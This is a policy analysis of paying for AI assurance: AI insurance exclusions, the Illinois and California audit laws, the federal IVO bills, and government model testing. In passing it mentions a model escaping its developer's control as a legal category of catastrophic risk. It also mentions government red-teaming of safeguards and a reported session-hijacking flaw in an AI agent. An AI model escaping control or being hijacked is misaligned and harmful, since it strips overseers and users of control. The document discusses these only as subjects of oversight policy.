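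Insurers have started to prepare exclusions for AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, an American body that writes standard policy wording (and is unrelated to the standards organisation ISO), introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* explains that they define generative AI as any model trained on data that can create content or responses, which would clearly include the claims agent. By July, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes was seeing more and more insurers ask state regulators for permission to use these forms, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

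*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026. It also cites a press report that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. These figures measure permissions, and an insurer with permission may still leave the exclusion out of a given policy. The best-known exclusion form also applies only to bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as defamation). A wrongly rejected claim is a financial loss, which usually falls under professional liability cover, so the software company would also need to read its other policies.

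Some in the insurance industry do not want broad AI exclusions. Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, reports that John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty". His colleague Nick Studer said that some AI risks cannot be separated from the risks that policies already cover. The insurer Chubb similarly treats AI as something that multiplies existing risks. If this approach prevails, ordinary policies will still cover most AI losses. Underwriters may add some questions about AI to their forms, but that would create much less work for assessors than a separate AI insurance market.

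An exclusion also creates demand for testing only if somebody sells the cover back to companies that test. A few insurers now sell AI cover. CFC wrote it into seven kinds of policy in June 2026 and extended it to intellectual property in September, according to *CFC adds affirmative AI cover to its IP policy* (Recamara, 2026). *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that Cowbell launched a separate policy in November for smaller companies that use AI agents. But an insurer can cover AI explicitly without having tested anything. Two of CSIS's examples come closer to what the commercial view predicts. Munich Re insures the performance of a mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself, and Beazley's underwriters ask about AI governance before they offer cover.

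The market for AI liability insurance is still tiny. CSIS puts the highest coverage limits at $25–50 million per customer, and Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* calls the total premium for dedicated AI liability cover "immaterial". Claims that assurance lowers premiums come mostly from sales material. Kovrr's *Receive Up to a 20% Discount on Your AI Insurance Premium* advertises a discount to companies that monitor their AI risk with its software, and techUK writes that effective assurance reduces premiums, but neither gives an example of a premium that fell. No insurer seems to have published a case in which a test result or certificate lowered the price of a named company's AI policy.

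### What buyers have done so far

Sellers of AI products believe that certificates help them win customers. Lovable, whose software lets people build apps by describing them, got an AIUC-1 certificate with insurance through Lloyd's of London. *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* (Stan, 2026) describes the target as procurement teams. A co-founder of ElevenLabs said the certificate would help companies "deploy at scale with confidence" (Insurtech Insights, *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*). Both companies spent money and staff time on certification, which is better evidence of what sellers expect than a survey answer, but it doesn't show whether any customer signed because of the certificate.

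Armilla, which sells AI insurance, reports in *From ISO/IEC 42001 Certification to Insurable AI* that more than 200 organisations have ISO/IEC 42001 certificates and that a growing number of buyers write the standard into their tenders. The certificates are real and voluntary, but 200 is a small number compared with all the companies that make or use AI products. The claim about tenders would be the more important of the two if anyone published a count of such tenders. A comparison of how long certified and uncertified suppliers take to close similar deals would be even better evidence.

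Investors have also backed the idea. AIUC started with $15 million in July 2025 and had raised $40 million by September 2026 (Neely 2026, *AIUC $40m*). The funding gives the company time to find customers but doesn't prove that it has any.

The most optimistic evidence comes from surveys. The Geneva Association, an insurance industry research body, found that more than 90% of businesses believed they needed insurance against AI risks. Trout and colleagues add that over two-thirds would pay at least 10% more for it. On an ordinary premium of £100,000, 10% is £10,000, which must cover the extra losses before any of it can fund testing. But Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence about AI risk to underwriters, says in Hinton (2026), *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, that most companies have not bought AI-specific policies.

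Supporters can fairly reply that people don't buy what they think they already have, and that demand will appear once more policies contain exclusions. The next few rounds of renewals should test this. But underwriters would also have to become more demanding, because those who are already satisfied with how their customers manage AI risk will not ask for a certificate. In a survey cited by Trout and colleagues, nearly half of the underwriters at Lloyd's thought their customers managed that risk adequately, while in another only one business in five said it had mature governance for autonomous agents.

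### The cyber-insurance precedent

Both sides cite the history of cyber-insurance. Ordinary policies at first covered cyber losses without mentioning them, then insurers excluded those losses, and then specialists sold separate policies for them. The law firm Fenwick thinks AI insurance is following a similar path.

Cyber-insurers did change some behaviour by requiring basic precautions such as multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password). Trout and colleagues also point out that in 2020, during a surge of ransomware attacks, the gap in claims as a share of premiums between the best and worst quarter of large American cyber-insurers widened from 53 to 74 percentage points. They attribute this partly to better selection of customers and help with security. In a German survey, losses at insured businesses grew by about 70% over four years, against 250% in the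 economy as a whole. Neither comparison isolates the effect of insurance, because careful companies may be more likely to buy cover and careful insurers more likely to accept them. But insurers that select careful customers still create demand for proof of care, even if the selection makes nobody safer.

But cyber-insurers competed for customers before the ransomware surge and were slow to insist on precautions, then raised prices sharply when the losses came. *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal study of responsibility for AI systems, notes that they struggled to identify which security measures reduced risk most, even as their questionnaires grew more detailed. CSIS says that the market took about 20 years to mature and never built a way to verify what customers told it. The most important lesson for assurance may be that a large insurance market can exist for decades and still rely mainly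 on questionnaires.

Trout and colleagues conclude that insurers must cooperate this time, by sharing incident data, agreeing on clear wording and setting minimum requirements. They admit that competition discourages this, because an insurer with good private data can win business from its rivals. Competition law also limits what insurers may agree among themselves. So the plan includes a good deal of government action, such as compulsory reporting of severe incidents and a deadline for ending silent cover. They evidently don't expect buyers and insurers to build the market entirely on their own.

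### Cheap certificates, missing data and harm to outsiders

Some buyers only want a document for their records and will take the cheapest one that satisfies their board. Supporters of the commercial view answer that insurers have to be stricter because they pay for the losses. That holds when losses arrive soon and the insurer can trace them to the product. But Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists critics' examples of insurers that underpriced risks to win market share and even encouraged box-ticking that helped customers avoid liability. An assessor's strictness also depends on who pays them, an effect that experiments have tested in other industries.

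Insurers also lack claims data. Doyle of Marsh described "very limited claim activity to date" for AI. Trout and colleagues reply that old claims would mislead because AI changes so quickly, and that tests of the current product can be used instead. They add that insurers already know what many losses cost, because a leak of customer data costs much the same whether a person or an agent caused it. This argument is reasonable for the severity of losses but weaker for their probability. Insurance Thought Leadership points out that an agent's rate of invented facts varies with the test questions, the evaluator, the model version and the business setting, and that underwriters need to know how such a score relates to actual losses. Only claims can establish that link. Until there are more claims, a discount for good test results is largely a guess, and a cautious insurer will keep it small.

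The most serious difficulty, at least for products like the claims agent, is that the buyer may not bear the harm. If the difference of 60 between a safe and an unsafe agent falls entirely on policyholders, both agents are worth 100 to the home insurer, and it has no reason to pay for a certificate that distinguishes them. It may even prefer the unsafe agent, because rejecting valid claims saves the insurer money.

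Lawsuits can correct this by making the home insurer bear the policyholders' losses. CSIS cites figures from Testudo, which sells AI insurance, showing that the cumulative number of American lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. But few people sue over a rejected claim for £300, and many never find out that the decision was wrong. Complaints to regulators and damage to the home insurer's reputation also help, but only if somebody notices a pattern.

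Insurers may be unable to build this market for the most capable models, because the potential losses are so large. CSIS reports that OpenAI can get only about $300 million of cover, and Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to provide almost none for catastrophes above $50 billion. Trout concludes that insurance could reduce harm most in such catastrophes, because market pressure already gives companies some reason to prevent smaller product failures. But he doubts that the right kind of insurer will appear by default, so he suggests that governments require the major developers to insure against catastrophic risks, ideally through a specialised insurer that the developers own jointly.

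## The view that law must create the market

Trout's suggestion that governments make the major developers insure against catastrophes is one version of the argument that law must create the market. Supporters of this argument accept that buyers and insurers will pay for some assurance. But they doubt that many developers will volunteer for an examination they might fail, so they want the law to require one or to reward the companies that take it. In 2026 Illinois passed the first American law requiring audits of frontier developers, California passed two laws about auditors, and members of Congress drafted more ambitious plans.

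### Why a developer might not volunteer

A company that undergoes a rigorous audit takes on burdens beyond the fee. Outsiders read its confidential documents, its engineers stop work to answer questions, and its release may slip while a competitor's goes ahead. The report may also contain a finding that a journalist, or a lawyer for someone the model has harmed, can quote. Much of the benefit goes to other people. An audit showing that one company controls its models well may make the public less worried about AI in general, which helps its competitors, and an audit that prevents a catastrophe mostly protects people outside the company.

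Suppose there are only two developers. A hard audit costs the developer that buys it 5 and creates public confidence worth 4 to each developer.

| | B has an audit | B has no audit |
|---|---|---|
| A has an audit | A gains 3, B gains 3 | A loses 1, B gains 4 |
| A has no audit | A gains 4, B loses 1 | Both gain 0 |

A is better off by 1 without an audit, whatever B does. The same is true of B, so neither buys one, although both would gain if both did. A law requiring audits would solve the problem. So would a reward worth more than 1 to each audited company, or an expected fine of more than 1 for each company that skipped the audit.

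The numbers are invented, and they favour the legal view because they split the confidence equally between the two companies. If 6 of the 8 went to the company that bought the audit, both companies would buy one without any law. So the two views differ largely on who benefits from an audit. An insurer can reward the supplier of a claims agent that tests well, which makes the commercial view fairly plausible for such products. The commercial view is less plausible for the danger that a frontier model helps somebody build a weapon, because customers can't buy protection from that for themselves alone.

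### Regulatory markets and the IVO

Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, proposed regulatory markets in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019) and developed the idea in a second paper in 2023. They argue that governments lack the expertise to write detailed rules for AI, while self-regulation leaves companies unaccountable to the public. In a regulatory market, the government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Companies must buy the services of a licensed regulator but can choose which one, so regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods.

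Suppose a government decided that claims agents may wrongly reject no more than 2% of valid claims. One private regulator might test every agent on fresh disputes before each update, while another monitored live decisions and rechecked a sample. The home insurer would have to hire one of them but could choose which. Officials would draw their own samples from each regulator's clients and revoke the licence of any regulator whose clients kept exceeding 2%.

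The system depends on that last check, because private regulators could otherwise win clients by being lenient. Officials can check outcomes such as rejected claims, which are common enough to count, but catastrophes are too rare. If ten developers went five years without one, officials would have 50 company-years of data, and by the rule of three they could exclude only rates above about 6% a year per developer. They would therefore have to judge the regulators' methods, which requires much of the expertise that governments are assumed to lack.

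Fathom promotes a related model built on independent verification organisations (IVOs), private assessors that a government designates or licenses. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the source of California's bill on IVOs. According to a summary in LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*, the original bill would have had approved private bodies certify AI systems, and could have rewarded developers with protection in lawsuits over certified models. The summary mentions a legal presumption, which in such cases generally means that the court assumes the developer took reasonable care unless the injured person proves otherwise.

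Such an offer could persuade a developer to take an examination that no law requires. It would also make the certifier's strictness much more important, because a lenient certificate, which normally misleads only the people who rely on it, would also weaken the legal claims of people who had never heard of it. Developers would have a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier, and the state would have to detect when they had found one. California's legislature dropped the presumption before it passed the bill.

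### Illinois requires an audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) in early July 2026. California and New York already had similar laws on frontier models, but neither requires an audit (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

The Act applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its audit requirement applies only to those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The software company behind the claims agent would not normally be covered.

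From January 2028, each of these large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with certain weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control. This definition excludes other large-scale harms, such as a model wrongly rejecting a million insurance claims.

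Every year the developer must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance with the section of the Act that contains the duties on frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of risks from internal use and truthful statements. That section requires the framework to say how the developer identifies and responds to safety incidents, so the auditor would check whether the developer follows its own procedure. The audit does not cover the duty to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours or the protection for whistleblowers, which are outside that section. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit more broadly, as covering compliance with the Act's obligations, and Latham & Watkins say much the same.

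Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety. The developer must give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the work, though it may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls.

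A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the state's attorney general can sue. For a company with revenue of $500 million, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's sales, and for the largest developers it is a far smaller share. If a thorough audit cost $5 million, a company that cared only about money might prefer to pay the first fine. Few companies would probably do so openly, because the damage to their reputation and the risk of further cases would outweigh the savings.

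The law has created customers before most of the suppliers exist. Latham & Watkins expect few auditors to qualify at first, because financial auditors may lack the technical knowledge and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence. They advise developers to start looking for an auditor now, and Levi and colleagues suggest a trial audit before the law requires one, so some paid work may begin in 2027. But there won't be many customers. If ten developers each paid $5 million a year, the market would be worth $50 million a year, enough to support a few specialist firms but not a broad industry that also tests claims agents.

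### California regulates the assessors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed both California laws on 9 September 2026. SB 813 concerns the designation of IVOs, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. Some accounts of SB 813 describe provisions that the legislature removed. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), for instance, prints the final text below a summary that still describes a state AI commission. According to a California State Assembly analysis, this commission would have published a minimum standard based on California law and an advanced standard for systems that substantially exceeded it. The enacted law contains neither the commission nor the two standards.

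Under the final text, California's Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to decide how assessors apply to become IVOs, what qualifies them and when they lose the designation. It must consider their expertise, independence and handling of conflicts of interest. It must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. An applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods. Clients may pay an IVO at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result.

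The law requires no company to hire an IVO. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary. The final version, which the state Senate approved 37 to 0, placed no new duty on AI developers.

The original legal reward has been reduced to a sentence about lawsuits. If somebody claims that an AI system caused harm, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A developer could point to its audit as evidence of care, and the court would decide how much weight to give it. This is a much smaller reward than a presumption, because courts might well have considered such evidence anyway. Under the law, failing to meet one of these standards also does not by itself make a company liable.

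SB 813 is closer to a government quality mark for assessors than to a regulatory market. California sets no outcome for the IVOs to achieve and doesn't require companies to buy their services. The designation could still help with the problem Shea Brown described, that buyers can't tell which assessors are competent. An insurer in California that already wanted a test might prefer an IVO to an unknown firm, even for a test unrelated to catastrophes, since the law covers AI systems in general.

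AB 1405 is stricter. From January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering, according to the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The term means an audit of the controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. An assessor who tested the claims agent's accuracy for the insurer's own information would probably not need to register.

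A registered auditor must tell the Government Operations Agency which procedures and standards it uses, and the agency publishes these on its website. The auditor must also keep its evidence for ten years and state in its reports what it did not assess and where it lacked access or information. Such a statement would help an insurer compare the £60,000 test with the £10,000 scan, because it would show that nobody had settled any disputes again.

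The auditor may not evaluate its own work, or assign anyone who in the past year had material responsibility at the client for the subject of the audit. An earlier version also barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after an audit. The final version bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit, so an auditor could still hope for an offer soon afterwards. Licensed accountants satisfy the rules on independence and reports by following their own profession's standards, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints about them, which gives accounting firms an easier start than specialist AI auditors.

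The register creates no demand for audits either. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told the regulatory news service MLex (2026) that the two laws are a first step towards audit requirements. She expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit". That is plausible as a forecast of new bills, but under the laws already passed, the first compulsory audits of frontier developers start in 2028, in Illinois.

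### Two federal plans

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, backed a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. In July Obernolte followed with a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Both would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs, so they come much closer to a regulatory market than California's law does. Neither had become law by September, when McNerney justified California's action by saying that Washington was "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's safety risks.

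| | June discussion draft | July FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who licenses IVOs | The director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Department of Commerce | The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Which frontier developers must hire an IVO | Those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over three years |
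| What the IVO examines | Whether the developer complies with its framework and the rules, and whether its precautions are adequate | Whether its precautions are adequate |
| How often | Every six months | At least every six months |
| Separate compliance audit | None, because the IVO does both | Yearly, by any competent independent third party, for developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years |
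| When the IVO duty starts | Within a year of the law's enactment | A year after the first IVO with room for a client gets a licence, or 90 days after the developer qualifies, if later |
| Lawsuits against IVOs over catastrophes | Barred, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury | The same |

The July bill divides the work between two kinds of assessor. A developer with $200 million of revenue and $3 billion of AI spending over three years would need the yearly compliance audit but no IVO. The Illinois audit would not apply to it, because its revenue is too low. Counting spending makes sense, since a company can build a dangerous model long before earning much from it. But the IVO requirement also has a revenue test, so a developer that spent $30 billion over three years and had $4 billion of revenue would still not need an IVO.

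The July bill's later start addresses a problem in the June draft, which could have required developers to hire a licensed IVO before any existed. The July bill would also require the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, to report every year on how many IVOs there are, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are of the AI industry. Its drafters evidently did not assume that a legal duty alone would produce a healthy market.

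Such a market would be very small. With five very large developers and three IVOs, at least one IVO would have only one client, and another could lose half its income if one client left. Hadfield and Clark's competition between regulators needs enough developers and enough IVOs, and the July bill's thresholds are probably too high for that.

Under both plans, an IVO would lose its licence if the models it had verified failed to reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation. This is the federal equivalent of removing a lenient private regulator. The June draft makes no exception for an IVO whose client ignored its advice, so an IVO might avoid the clients that most needed scrutiny. The July bill gives IVOs a better reason to report problems, because it lets an IVO keep its licence if it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

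The federal plans' rule on lawsuits, by contrast, would protect the assessor. A person injured in a catastrophe could not sue a licensed IVO for carelessness, and an IVO that had followed its legal obligations could not be guilty of wilful misconduct. The early California bill would have protected developers instead. The practical argument for protecting assessors is that a firm that earned a few million dollars from an assessment could never pay for a billion-dollar disaster and might refuse the work. But this protection removes the financial stake that Trout and colleagues consider the main advantage of insurers over other assessors, so the threat of losing a licence would have to replace it.

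The June draft would also stop states from specifically regulating the development of AI models, which would threaten at least part of the Illinois law. This ban and the IVO requirement would both expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. An assessor deciding whether to hire and train specialists would have to consider that it might lose its compulsory customers soon after the first assessments. The Illinois law, by contrast, would let developers comply with a federal law instead of the state's rules if the federal law required equivalent or stricter audits and incident reports.

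### Following a plan and having a safe model

The laws and bills use similar words for different examinations. Suppose a developer commits in its framework not to release a model that completes more than half of a set of tasks related to biological weapons. The developer runs the tasks, the model completes 40% of them, and the developer releases it.

A compliance auditor checks that the company used the tasks it had named, recorded the result correctly and applied its own limit. An assessor of adequacy asks whether half the tasks is a sensible limit, whether the tasks resemble what an attacker would need to do, and whether the company's other precautions would stop an attacker. A tester tries to get dangerous help from the model directly, perhaps with better prompts than the company used. The tester may find that the model can complete 70% of the tasks, even though the compliance auditor's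 favourable report is accurate.

Illinois requires the first of these examinations. Its legislature listed ten subjects that a framework must cover, including risk thresholds, security and the use of third parties, but set no minimum level of safety for them. A developer that promises little can therefore pass more easily than one that promises a lot. An auditor would have a deviation to report if a company promised to test its models every week and did so every ten days, but not if it promised one test a year and carried it out. A developer may also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

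Publication limits this problem somewhat, because journalists, customers and competitors can see who has promised less. Compliance audits are also practical, because two auditors who read the same records should usually agree on whether a company ran a test it had promised, and accounting firms already know how to do such work. An audit can catch a company that advertises precautions it never takes, which would be real progress for outsiders who have had to trust the company's word.

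The July federal bill would add the second examination for very large developers and have the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for frameworks. IVOs could obtain access to systems and staff as well as documents, so they could test a model themselves, but the bill doesn't require them to. They would judge whether the developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as precautions good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each.

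This resembles the outcome that a government sets in a regulatory market, but nobody can measure it the way they can measure an error rate. Suppose an IVO expects a model to produce benefits worth $200 billion and puts the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe at 10%. The expected loss is $100 billion, so the model passes. If another IVO with the same evidence puts the chance at 30%, the expected loss is $300 billion and the model fails. Federal rules on assessment methods might narrow the gap between their estimates, but until they did, a developer would have a reason to hire the first IVO.

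### What happens after a bad report

In Illinois the auditor gives its report to the developer. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. The auditor's recommendations are not binding. A bad report doesn't stop a release or lead to an automatic fine, though the attorney general could use it in a case against a developer that had broken its own framework.

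California lets the client decide what to do about an assessment's result. An IVO must report to the state each year on its methods, its funding and any governance changes that affect its independence, but it need not say which companies did badly. The insurer could commission an assessment of its claims agent and keep an unfavorable result private unless another law required disclosure.

The July federal bill has a fuller procedure. The IVO sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't delay or soften it first. The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO what it has done or will do about the recommendations, and the IVO then has seven days to say whether that is enough. The developer sends this opinion to the Under Secretary and publishes the assessment with redactions. Failing to take part can cost up to $1 million per violation, and each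 day counts as a new violation.

However, the bill's section on IVOs does not expressly require the developer to carry out the recommendations. If the IVO believes that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then order the company to suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. But if a model is inadequately controlled without posing an imminent catastrophic risk, the developer could publish the criticism and change nothing. Pressure to act would then have to come from customers, insurers and courts, so even this compulsory system would partly depend on the incentives behind the commercial view.

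The June draft is slower in an emergency. It gives an IVO seven days to refer a developer to the Attorney General, and only when the developer's failure to comply with the IVO rules poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

### Objections to compulsory audits

Witnesses disagreed about California's AB 1405 at a committee hearing in July 2025, according to Citizen Portal's *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025), an AI-written summary. A serious objection to compulsory audits is that auditors have no settled standards to follow. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but these are much better established for company accounts than for frontier models. California's final text requires registered auditors to follow widely recognised standards only where appropriate ones are available. This avoids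 imposing an impossible duty, but two registered auditors may do very different work.

Supporters of the legal view can reply that standards will not arrive first, because assessors and customers are waiting for each other, the coordination failure that Frontier Economics described. A fixed date would end the wait, and the first audits would show which methods work. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* puts the time available in Illinois at about a year and a half. This reply is stronger for compliance audits, which can use methods from accountancy, than for judgements about whether a model is safe. Another risk is that the first methods become permanent because companies have already paid to comply with them.

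Cost is a more serious objection for small companies than for the developers that Illinois covers. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports that the Government Operations Agency expected an earlier version of the register to cost it $5–10 million a year. If 100 auditors split $5 million of that equally, each would pay $50,000 a year, which accounting firms could afford more easily than a small specialist. The final law limits fees to the reasonable cost of running the scheme but doesn't require them to cover all of it, so the state could charge less.

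Developers also face what Levi and colleagues call an emerging patchwork of state laws. The legislation responds by letting the same work meet more than one requirement. Under SB 813, the agency must accept existing audits and reports for its own purposes where practicable, and Illinois has its provision for an equivalent federal law. This should reduce duplication if the states agree on what counts as equivalent.

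Liability gives developers another reason to be cautious about audits. A report that lists unsolved problems could help an injured person show that the company knew about them. This may discourage voluntary audits in particular, because a company can avoid having such a report by not commissioning an audit. The law could make audits compulsory, or it could offset the risk by presuming that audited companies took reasonable care. Compulsory audits seem better for injured people, since they produce the evidence without weakening their claims.

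Open models, whose developers publish the trained model for anyone to download and modify, fit these laws least well. An auditor can check what the developer did before publication, but neither can control or withdraw the copies afterwards. It is also unclear who would count as a developer. The Illinois threshold counts the computing power used in both a model's original training and later modifications. On one reading, a large insurer that adapted an open frontier model for its claims department could become a frontier developer, and its insurance revenue would put it above $500 million. The legislature probably didn't intend this. The July federal bill largely avoids the problem for audits, because it applies them only to companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years.

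## Alternatives to private assessors: government testing, developer responsibility and caution about certificates

The laws and bills of 2026 would still leave most assessments to private firms, but other proposals would give those firms less to do. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, a September 2026 article from a digital rights advocacy group, mentions proposals for a single independent testing body, for a government agency that would approve AI systems before release, and for placing outsiders inside AI companies. People who want a smaller role for private assessors mostly argue that governments should do the testing, that developers should answer for their own products, or that nobody should issue certificates until the tests are better.

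### The case for government testers

A realistic test of whether a new model could help attack a power grid depends on knowing the grid's weaknesses, the methods hostile states use and how much of this is already public. Intelligence agencies know far more about this than audit firms do, and they can't share most of it. A government tester also doesn't need the developer's fee, so it can report a bad result without losing a client. A legislature can force developers to hand over a model, whereas a private assessor sees only what its contract allows.

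Government testers in Britain and the United States already have public funding and colleagues with classified knowledge, but they depend on developers to give them access voluntarily.

The UK's AI Security Institute began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Developers give it early access to some models. Its staff test whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, how much it can do without human help, and how easily an attacker can get round its safeguards. They use sets of questions, practical tasks and red-teaming by specialists, and then give the developer their findings. In late 2024 the institute and its American counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and published reports comparing them with other models. The institute is not a regulator and can't stop a release. It also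 doesn't declare models safe, so its tests are not a form of certification.

The American counterpart is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that CAISI had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and announced more in May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Like the British institute, it concentrates on national security. Government testers have found real faults. OpenAI reported in 2025 that CAISI had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could let an attacker take over a user's session, and that the company fixed them within one business day.

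Neither institute is likely to test the insurer's claims agent, because wrongly rejecting a water damage claim does not threaten national security. Their work might still make the agent's underlying model harder to hijack.

### Thirty days of access under the June 2026 order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (Executive Office of the President, 2026), an order that gave several agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of models' advanced hacking abilities and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, makes that determination.

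The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can use it to ask whether its model counts, give the government access to the model, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that will get it early.

Under the order, the government can have access to a model for up to 30 days before its release to other trusted partners. Press reports, including *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026), instead counted the 30 days back from the public release. If those partners get a model on 1 May and the public gets it on 1 June, the government could have it from 1 April, two months before the public does.

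An earlier outline proposed 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Trump called off a signing ceremony in May because he feared that the policy would make America lose its lead over China. A month is probably enough for automated tests, which can be run against many practice targets at once, but it leaves less time to investigate a surprising result or to start again if the developer changes the model in the third week.

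The order also states that the section gives agencies no authority to require a licence or clearance for new models. The White House said that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models". A developer that expects an embarrassing result can therefore decline testing, although it might hesitate to offend a government that is also a large customer. Compulsory access would require a law that the United States does not currently have.

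### The dispute over the unpublished framework

By September 2026 the administration still had not published the framework. In a letter on 9 September from the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), 28 organisations asked Trump to release it. The signatories included Public Citizen, which campaigns for consumers, and Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for smaller government. They accepted that some parts might have to stay secret but wanted to see the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details.

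They gave several reasons. Officials who see a model first may gain the power to restrict public access to it. If only the largest companies know the rules, smaller and open-source developers are at a disadvantage, and those companies may gain too much influence over their own regulation. Congress was also working on rules for frontier models and could not take account of a framework it had not fully seen.

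There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, since a developer could train its model to do well on published questions and an attacker might learn something from some of them. But these reasons don't apply to the rules on who makes the decisions, how long they take and what happens after a bad result, so the administration could publish those and keep the questions classified.

Secrecy also makes the tests less useful to everyone else. Under the June order, agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The results may help the government protect its own networks and the developer fix its model, but a company that buys a product built on the model may never see them.

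### Political pressure and scarce staff

Government testers can have interests even if they take no fee. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told O'Brien that the NSA director's wide discretion set a "dangerous precedent". He feared that the government could "weaponize" the process against companies it was fighting with, such as Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the Pentagon. Officials could also be too lenient, because an administration that wants US companies to stay ahead of China has a reason to overlook a problem that would delay a release.

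Hatheway also argues that evaluations by CAISI, which describes itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" within government, may be rigorous but are not free of the industry's influence. She would prefer a network of research institutes at universities and non-profits, with their own computers and stable funding. The institutes would publish their methods and results, and would examine privacy and the reliability of information as well as security.

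Public bodies of either kind would have to compete for staff. Hatheway reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go directly into the private sector, and that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power. Defense One reported that the US Tech Force, which the June order uses to recruit cyber security specialists, launched in December and had taken on 10 people by late May.

Testing only the most capable models may be manageable for a government. If five developers each released four such models a year, and the government tested each one for 30 days, it would be testing about 1.6 models at a time on average (5 × 4 × 30 / 365). Testing every claims agent, hiring tool and customer-service chatbot would require a far larger organisation.

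### New York's plan

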